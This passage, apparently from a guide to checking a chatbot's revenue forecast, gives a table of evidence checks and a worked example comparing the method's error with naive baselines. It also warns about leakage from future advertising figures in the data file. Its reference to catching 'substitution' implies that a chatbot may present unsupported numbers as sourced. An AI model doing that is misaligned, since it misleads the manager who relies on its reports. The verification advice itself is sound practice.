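| Source of each input | A cell that contains the number, a calculation that gives it, or an open assumption | Zhu and colleagues tested a required evidence heading, but only as part of a larger format |
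| Comparison with the naive forecast | A smaller error than repeating the latest quarter | A standard test of forecasts, but we know of no test of it as a way to catch substitution |
| Out-of-sample error | An average error for quarters that the method had not seen | Also standard for forecasts, and also untested for this purpose as far as we know |

Suppose revenue in the four quarters of 2025 was 800, 850, 950 and 1,000. A naive forecast made at the end of March would have repeated 800 and missed the next three quarters by 50, 150 and 200, or 133 on average. If the chatbot's method missed by 160 on average, the manager would do better with the naive forecast. If it missed by 60, that would be encouraging, but three quarters are too few to prove much.

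Repeating the latest quarter is also a poor baseline for a business with a busy autumn. At the end of 2025, it would give 4,000 for the next year because it uses the best quarter's figure for all four. Repeating all four quarters of 2025 would give 3,600, so the manager should ask for that comparison as well.

The file also contains the real advertising figures for the rest of 2025, which nobody would have known on March 31. So the manager should check that the code for the test uses rows after the first quarter of 2025 only to measure the error.
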